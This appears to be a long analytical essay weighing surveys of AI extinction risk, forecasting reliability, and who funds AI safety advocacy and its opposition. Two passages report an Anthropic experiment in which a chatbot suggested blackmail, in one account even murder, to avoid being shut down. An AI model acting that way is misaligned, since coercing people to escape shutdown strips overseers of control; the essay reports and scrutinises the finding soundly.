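| How likely is it that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is it that human inability to control advanced AI causes this? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| How likely is it that future AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

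The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. Researchers therefore disagree widely, and few would recognise the median of 5% as a shared view.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet the median in the second row is twice as high. Respondents were assigned a version of the question at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects and cite another study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The lower answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events,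 such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

Quoting the result as a 5% chance of extinction is also wrong, because the question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that extinction may account for only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Advocates rarely quote the same survey's finding that 55% of the researchers asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

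### Who answered, and who didn't

Some of the survey's critics were people AI Impacts had invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

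Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote the Abundance Institute's study of "technopanic", told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to that movement. Her complaint is about who chooses the questions, so it could be fair even if every answer was honest. The magazine's headline made a stronger claim than the article, whose subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased".

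If people like Dietterich decline and worried people accept, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant worked through a case in which worried researchers are three times as likely to reply. If 40% of respondents then put the risk at 10% or more, only about a fifth of the field does. Likewise, if half of respondents say 5% or more, only a quarter of the field thinks so, and the field's median is below 5%.

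AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote it.

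AI Impacts' reply about funders is weaker. The group says it has little incentive to please anyone because it has found money easily. But a group whose results disappointed its funders might not find money so easily, and an outsider can't tell whether it would. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it can't eliminate non-response bias.

These faults affect how well the survey represents AI researchers, but they hardly matter to whether AI is dangerous, because researchers' guesses were never strong evidence of that. Respondents to the same survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a mathematics problem in the category that includes the Riemann hypothesis, and it took three. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. Even with a threefold bias, a quarter of the field would put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

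### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

A later and larger survey from University College London produced the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). It seems to contradict this one, but the 3% and the 5% measure different things. The later survey used open-ended questions, which record what comes to mind first, so a researcher who answers "disinformation" may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts says the later survey's response rate was 4%.

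Who is surveyed matters even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

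*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Intelligibberish reports that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument depends. Advocates conclude that most experts haven't considered the argument, but a sceptic can answer that the figure is equally consistent with the argument being studied mainly by people who already find it plausible.

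The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asks a more careful question. It defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years, and it surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Quoting the 10% without that condition misquotes the survey.

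The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who usually give the lowest figures for extinction, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. So forecasters who consider extinction very unlikely may still expect something close to what California's law calls a catastrophe.

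The Forecasting Research Institute has also made a mistake. It asked experts what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. Its report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics noticed, according to a participant in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The error counts against the first version of the report, but correcting it is a reason to trust the institute somewhat more.

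People may also ask a chatbot for an estimate. Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models probably repeat what people have published, so their agreement adds almost no evidence to the surveys and gives the false impression that researchers agree.

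### Whether extinction can have a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on these numbers, however carefully someone collects them. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government owes people a reason for limiting their freedom and that forecasters can't provide one.

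A probability estimate could be based on a record of similar events, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. An estimate could also be based on a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from giant asteroids by extrapolating from the size and frequency of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.

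People might still trust a forecaster who has been right about elections and wars, even if she can't explain her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating a very small risk. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster more the less likely she thought the actual outcome was. Under this rule, a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million loses about 0.01 points a question, while one who says 60% when the true chance is 80% loses about 0.09 on average. One ordinary misjudgement therefore loses as many points as nine exaggerations by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never goes below 1%.

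A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These points show that forecasters could exaggerate without being detected, but they don't show that forecasters do.

Molly Hickman, who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 9 February 2022, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, and raised it to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The probabilities were useful in this case, but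 invasions have many more precedents than the arrival of a superintelligence.

Another of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that readers can catch only because she gave numbers instead of writing "very unlikely". She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's starting estimate.

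Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. A reader's comment under their essay similarly argues that uncertainty should count against both sides. This is a good objection, because saying that a policy raises a risk means comparing the risk with and without the policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody can estimate either. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding who has to make the argument, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk.

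### What the forecasters' record shows so far

Hickman suggests trusting people who have been right about AI in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this idea on 169 participants in a 2022 tournament. The median AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the institute reports 12% for domain experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts, if they had to trust anyone, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists.

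The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the specialists. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no clear relation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views of long-term risk.

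So the record gives no general reason to prefer either the low figures or the high ones. It does count a little against the superforecasters' low figures from 2022, because those forecasters expected much slower progress in AI than has occurred, and the 2026 panel considered a catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether such a probability already accounts for what people will do about the danger. Someone may say 2% because she expects governments to intervene, and a politician who cites her estimate to argue against intervention has misunderstood it.

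A probability without a sound basis doesn't make the claim any more or less likely to be true, since a danger can exist even if people can't calculate it. But someone who presents a guess as a measurement is less reliable than someone who explains the guess, and so is a sceptic who says "zero" without an argument. For policy, it is safer to use a range. In Jones's model of how much spending the risk justifies, the best amount rises from nothing at a 0.1% risk to 15.8% of output at 1%, so a single survey median can't settle how much to spend. A rule that would be worthwhile even at 0.1% doesn't require agreement on the exact risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this kind, which help across a range of estimates.

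### The resignation and the open letter

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. A week later, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI himself, disputed many readers' impression that Coxon was a programmer who had become alarmed by his own work. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who chose his moment with the help of a network skilled in handling the media.

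Goertzel reports that in 2021, before working on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. Coxon told TIME that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Goertzel also mentions a $20,159 scholarship to Coxon in 2022 from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. His source is another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and he calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the individual records no longer seem to be public.

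Goertzel infers the orchestration from Coxon's background and from 80,000 Hours' public advice that people should take jobs at AI companies to change them from within. He cites no message, plan or payment connected with the resignation. He thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

An insider's resignation is striking partly because it suggests that something inside the company changed his mind. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, Coxon may have already held his views when he arrived, which would make his departure weaker evidence of such a change. But a fellowship at a college of political technology doesn't establish what he believed about extinction. He also left two months before his shares vested, which suggests he was sincere, though neither his sincerity nor his background determines whether he is right about the danger.

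In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Wang (2026) makes the bigger accusation that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 21st, and two members of Congress introduced bills on the 23rd. On the 28th, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Wang links both to effective altruism through their funders and their leaders' former jobs and donations.

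An open letter with 1,300 signatures needs organisers, and these ones gave their names. But "premeditated" means that people planned the campaign before the events that seemed to prompt it. Wang's dates don't show this, because the bills and the letter would also have followed the break-in if people were reacting to it. The personal ties don't show much either, because effective altruist donors have funded so much of the field that anyone who looked for such ties would find them, whether or not there was a plan. Wang even counts time spent at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, as a tie. A draft of the letter from before 21 July or messages about the resignation from before 8 September would be real evidence of planning.

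### The same accusation from the other side

Tyler Johnston accuses the AI industry of almost exactly the same thing. His *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) examines over 10,000 posts on X. He published it in Model Republic, which belongs to The Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account. Johnston therefore has a stake in the answer, as Goertzel does through his work on AGI.

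Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to find posts that attacked AI safety, and those posts led him to dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. The busiest accounts included the White House, Andreessen's investment firm, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and political groups with ties to the industry.

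Johnston chose the accounts because they had posted such attacks, so his data can show which of them posted most, but not what share of all the hostility came from the industry. A sudden rise also proves little, since Coxon's posts had 173 million views by then and everyone with an opinion on AI had a reason to write that week. Johnston also lists heavy posters with no known links to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss the fears as company hype. He has documented that people with money at stake pushed the backlash hard, but he only infers that they coordinated it, and would need messages or shared instructions to establish that. His case and Wang's fail at about the same point, and neither bears on whether AI is dangerous.

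### Paid creators and reporters who don't exist

Several safety groups pay people to make videos, and they spoke openly about it in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme, SciShow, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects. A fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of their content for eight weeks to AI's effects on society.

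Payment bought attention for the subject but apparently not Green's agreement, since he told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". A sponsored video is therefore better counted as part of ControlAI's campaign than as independent support for it.

Drew Spartz, a speaker at the fellowship's closing event, described a video he had made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the change is a reason to check his titles before believing them. It doesn't make the experiment itself any more or less credible.

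On the other side, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links all passed through the same tracking address. Many of the links ended in an address with a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some attacked "AI doomers", others called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke", and three promoted articles that were cautious about AI. Most of the posts gave no sign of payment.

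There is good evidence of the firm's role, but less about who its clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a dark-money group connected to Brockman and Andreessen. For most of the others, Model Republic infers the client from whose interests the post served. Nvidia gained from a post about chip sales, but that doesn't prove Nvidia paid for it.

Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes how a lawyer at Encode received questions from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named staff. Johnston could find no such reporter. A detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly written by AI and 28% as partly written by AI. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's public code also contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for background information "for the AI to use".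 The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the published articles as needing revision.

According to the headline, "OpenAI's super PAC" also appears to be funding the site. The link is a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, that also works for the super PAC. A shared consultant is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof of who funds the site.

Hidden payment damages a speaker's reliability more than open payment does. Readers who see 80 people recommend an article may think each of them judged it independently, when one client may have made the decision. If the reporter is invented, nobody's reputation suffers when the story is false. The articles' arguments about regulation or chip exports could still be sound, but readers would have to check them as if the articles were unsigned.

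### Alarm, balance and labels

*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviews a documentary that interviews risk advocates, AI optimists, ethics researchers and company heads. Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of false balance, which means presenting two positions as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. As an example, she says it puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". The charge holds only if the evidence is that lopsided, and it doesn't appear to be in a field whose answers range from 0% to 70%. The charge would be fair against a film that presented extinction as imminent, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for that.

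Weiss-Blatt's corrections of fact are more valuable. In the film, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish says that Anthropic's model learnt to blackmail "on its own". She replies that the researchers pressed the model hard and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. This does affect whether the claim is true, because the experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail under pressure, not that it tends to. She also rejects the slogan that the law regulates sandwiches more than AI, since existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already cover AI.

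She is less careful about motives. She quotes with approval a writer who says that people predict extinction despite knowing they have no evidence for it, though he doesn't support this claim about what they know.

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. These are good questions to ask anyone who makes predictions about AI, including the optimists, whom she largely exempts because they build things. She also reports that a Guardian article on the worst that AI could do had five times as many readers as one on the best it could do. Editors therefore have a reason to print alarming stories whether or not they are true, so the number of such headlines is very weak evidence of how serious the danger is.

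Alarm about AI can also put people in danger. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI allegedly threatened OpenAI staff. He believed the company would kill everyone, and the group had already expelled him and warned the police. Someone later threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". These incidents give advocates strong reasons to choose their words carefully and condemn violence, but they don't bear on whether the warnings are true or whether advocates who reject violence are reliable.

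"Doomer" is a poor label because it covers both a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and Yudkowsky, who is close to certain. "Cult" at least implies a claim that people can check. If members of a movement adopt a belief from one another, a hundred of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect something like this when they write that a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The AI Impacts survey offers a partial test, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject can't have learnt their answer from a movement, and their median was still 5%. The same question applies to investors and officials who repeat one another's posts about a "hoax", since they may not have reached that view independently either.

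## Tracing who pays whom

Some people call the warnings about AI a paid campaign, and others say the same of the backlash. Payments often leave records that can help test these claims. For AI, the records are good on philanthropists who worry about catastrophe, fair on election committees, and poor on think tanks and on non-profits that buy political advertising. The side that discloses more of its funding will therefore look better funded, relative to the other, than it is.

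### Where the records are and where they stop

| Record | What it shows | Where it goes blank |
|---|---|---|
| Funders' grant databases | Recipient, amount, date and a line on the purpose | Funders choose what to list, and when |
| US tax filings by non-profits (Form 990) | Income, spending and grants made | Most charities may black out donors' names, and a filing can appear almost two years after the payment |
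| Federal election filings | A super PAC's donors and spending | The donor may be a non-profit that names nobody, and payments made after one deadline stay hidden until the next |
| Lobbying registers | Who paid, how much and on what subject | Usually not which side the client took, and nothing on advertising or research |
| Share-listing documents | Directors' holdings and any stake above 5% | Smaller stakes, even when they are worth billions |

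US private foundations have to list the grants they make, so a donor's name that a charity blacks out in its own filing may still appear in the donor's filing. Suppose a think tank reports $10 million in income and foundations report giving it $3 million. The other $7 million may have come from companies, from individuals, or through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let people give without being named as the source. These filings don't show which, so an investigator who attributes the $7 million to a likely donor is guessing.

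Funders also change names, so anyone who searches only for "Coefficient Giving" will miss most of its history. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, it began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, became a separate non-profit in 2017, and took its current name in 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's money.

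Funding totals also need a date, because they can change. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a detailed record of who funds AI safety, reported that one of Coefficient's totals for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Manifund distributes money to safety projects itself, and it calls many of its figures best guesses.

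### Auditing a total of $2.879 billion

When Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025, he relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, as Fortune (2025) reported. She had by then traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a court later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In October 2026 she published a new total of $2.879 billion. Its five parts do add up to that sum, but they are not all the same kind of money. The table splits the largest part in two:

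| Part | Amount | Kind of money | What other records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | More than $1 billion | Projected | About $527 million in named grants by 1 November |
| Coefficient Giving, earlier years | Up to $1.034 billion | Granted, some of it payable over several years | $409 million in 2025 alone |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | Probably transferred, with an unknown part spent | $7.08 million in grants to others in 2025 |
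| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | Given or recommended | Matches the fund's own lifetime total |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 million | Unclear | $30 million in 2025 and up to $100 million planned for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | Possibly two-thirds estimate | $10 million in 2025 and an estimated $20 million in 2026 |

Coefficient says it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI, in 2026. Manifund counted $286.9 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds in Coefficient's database. Coefficient had also announced three grants that the database left out: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These bring the total to about $527 million, so roughly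 half of the projected billion had named recipients with two months of the year left. Coefficient may have made other grants without publishing them, but outsiders cannot count those as spent.

The Future of Life Institute both receives and gives money, so it is easy to count the same dollar more than once. A donor's gift to the institute, the institute's transfer to a sister organisation and that organisation's grant to a researcher may all be the same money, and only the grant pays for any work. Weiss-Blatt used to give a higher figure for the institute, $665 million. Much of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in tokens whose price fluctuated widely, so the two figures may reflect the value of the same gift at different times.

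The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in its main round for 2026. If Coefficient's part of the total already includes his contribution, the total counts it twice. Some of the money also has little to do with AI, since Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also funds work on animal welfare and democracy. The $30 million figure for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, exactly equals the sum of its announced grants for 2025 and Manifund's estimate for 2026. If that is where the figure came from, most of it was still an estimate.

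Without the projection, the $2.879 billion total falls to about $1.88 billion. Excluding the Future of Life Institute's share as well, because nobody can say how much of it the network has spent, leaves about $1.39 billion. The $2.879 billion figure may therefore overstate the money already spent by a factor of two.

As a measure of the whole field, though, the total may be too low. It has no separate entry for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and directed more than $60 million in 2025, or for the Astralis Foundation, which had raised more than $60 million by August 2026. Manifund's database, Trace, lists $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from over 800 funders since 2007. Weiss-Blatt is right that the movement has billions of dollars behind it.

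Her case is weaker if readers compare the new total with her old one. *2023*, her Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic, said that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into AI existential risk since 2014. That figure covered mainly Open Philanthropy, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and a smaller fund. In a post that survives in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she corrected this, writing that neither the half-billion figure nor a later one of $883 million had included the Future of Life Institute, and that about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, respectively, were more accurate.

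Counting only Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and leaving out the projection, the 2026 figure is about $1.25 billion, or two and a half times the $0.5 billion of three years earlier. The full $2.879 billion is almost six times the earlier figure, but more than half of that apparent increase comes from adding funders and counting future grants.

### How much of it pays for advocacy

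A grant to a university laboratory and a grant to a campaign both raise Weiss-Blatt's total, but only the campaign grant supports the charge that donors are buying public alarm. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means training people and supporting their careers. That figure doesn't show how much of the $409 million in the database went to something other than advocacy, because it seems to include grants that the database omits, and because fieldbuilding trains future campaigners as well as engineers.

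Individual entries don't settle it either. The grants page of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, listed these four under the single heading of potential risks from advanced AI, and Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records the fifth:

| Recipient | Amount | Research or advocacy? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley | $775,000 | Research |
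| A Berkeley training camp in testing AI for weaknesses | $100,000 | Training |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, for fieldbuilding | $441,613 | Training, for people who will work on policy |
| Epoch AI, general support | $4,132,488 | Research, which policymakers also use |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, general support over two years | $11,510,081 | Policy research, or advocacy, depending on the definition |

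About 68% of this money went to advocacy if policy think tanks count as advocacy, and none did if only campaigning counts. Five grants aren't a fair sample of 232, but the question of what counts as advocacy would come up throughout the list. Grants for "general support" are even harder to classify, since the recipient decides how to use the money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that a big part of her approach is trusting the judgement of expert grantmakers, so a grant's purpose can't be inferred from her own opinions either.

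The public records therefore don't support any estimate of the percentage spent on advocacy. They do show that a good deal of the money pays for research and some pays for groups whose job is to influence policy. US law allows charities to lobby only within limits and bars them from supporting candidates. Anyone calculating the percentage would have to define advocacy first, then read each recipient's accounts and apply the same definition to R Street and Cato.

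Moskovitz and Tuna also spend heavily on causes unrelated to AI. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt relayed Steven Pinker's complaint that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the couple's foundation and Coefficient would give $4.5 billion to global health charities from 2026 through 2028, including $1 billion in 2026, the same amount Coefficient is allocating to all catastrophic risks that year. The donors may still be wrong about AI.

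### Who pays for the opposition

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped to fund, is the best-documented source of money against strict AI rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, name the investor Ron Conway as its third major backer and say it started with more than $100 million. This figure needs the same checking as Weiss-Blatt's. By mid-October 2026, the super PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million in cash, together only about half of the $100 million. The rest may be unpaid pledges, running costs, or transfers to groups outside the count.

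Some of the pledged money never arrived. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide said Conway regretted giving. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter. A sister committee, Building the Future, also reported none but then spent $400,000 on a South Carolina race. Hashim and Irwin infer that it raised money after the 30 September deadline. They write for Transformer, whose publisher takes money from AI safety funders, but anyone can check these figures in the election filings.

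The money can be traced only as far as Build American AI, the dark-money group named on one of the paid influencer posts. Such a group has to report its income but not its donors. If its accounts follow the calendar year, its tax filing for 2026 may not be due until November 2027, a year after the election the money was meant to affect. Until then, an investigator can look for grants to the group in other non-profits' filings, disclaimers on advertisements, or transfers from a super PAC. A connection to Brockman and Andreessen makes them plausible donors but doesn't show what either gave.

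Innovation Council Action also campaigns against strict AI rules. Whether it has to disclose its donors depends on its legal form. Any part of it that registers as a super PAC must name its donors to the election authorities, but a non-profit arm doesn't have to.

Free-market institutes such as R Street, Cato and the Abundance Institute are charities, and their donors are mostly anonymous in the public copies of their tax filings. Some technology companies list the think tanks they support, but usually without amounts. The public can therefore find out roughly how much Coefficient gave to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but not how much, if anything, AI companies or their investors gave to the people arguing against it. This gap isn't evidence of secret payments, but it means that critics who demand to know who pays for the warnings can't answer the same question about the Abundance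 Institute's studies, including the one Weiss-Blatt co-wrote.

### Safety money in elections

Risk advocates now have election committees too. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reports an analysis that found safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The donors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because Leading the Future looked ready to punish any politician who spoke up. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a non-profit whose donors can stay anonymous. Leading the Future replied that a law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should be building a broad coalition.

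An AI company also finances this side. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI regulation and has its own super PACs. In October the Public First network gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The pro-Wiener committee's filings list Public First but not Anthropic. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Like Brockman's and Andreessen's money, the gift is company money spent on a debate about how to regulate companies.

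### Why the sums don't compare

Writers on both sides like to compare the other side's largest number with their own smallest. A sceptic can compare Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion in philanthropy with the $28.4 million that Leading the Future has spent, and conclude that the doomers have a hundred times as much. An advocate can answer with Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), a Chinese article on Coxon's resignation, which puts Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power at up to $517 billion, about 180 times Weiss-Blatt's total.

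A general-support grant to Epoch AI, which employs people to measure AI progress, is about $4 million. The same amount paid for a little less than a month of Leading the Future's campaigning in the autumn of 2026. It would cover about 40 minutes of Anthropic's contracts if they cost the full amount, spread evenly over ten years.

The funders also expect different things. An investor wants the money back with a profit, a campaign donor wants a result by election day, and a philanthropist may pay for research that nobody uses for a decade. The figures cover different periods, too. Weiss-Blatt's total spans many years, the election figures cover one two-year cycle, and the contracts run far into the future. Chip purchases aren't meant to persuade voters, but a company that has promised to pay for so many chips has a strong reason to care what voters and lawmakers decide.

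The two sides' election spending over the same period can be compared with some care. Up to mid-October 2026, the figures are $48 million for the safety side and $28.4 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates. The safety figure includes gifts by individuals and the other covers a single network, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, or even be reversed once dark money is included. Even so, it is no longer accurate to describe the campaign as industry money against unpaid volunteers.

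### Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Several of the largest donors to AI safety, including Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Longterm Wiki puts the stake's value at the time at $500 million.

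Bass (2026), a critic who calls his posts on X an audit of Anthropic's finances, puts the Anthropic stake at more than $7.7 billion by September 2026. He says that Good Ventures holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. The rise is plausible, given how much Anthropic's value has grown, but Bass's figure is an estimate, and the couple have not publicly identified the holder. Even at $7.7 billion, the stake would be about 0.5% of the company, far below the 5% at which a listed company has to name a shareholder. But large institutional investors generally have to report their listed shares every quarter, so the holder may become public in 2027.

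The transfer addresses the concern about personal profit, but a charity that holds the shares can still give away far more if the price rises. On Bass's figures, the gain since early 2025 would be about $7.2 billion, two and a half times Weiss-Blatt's total. If the non-profit funds AI safety work, its grantees have some reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

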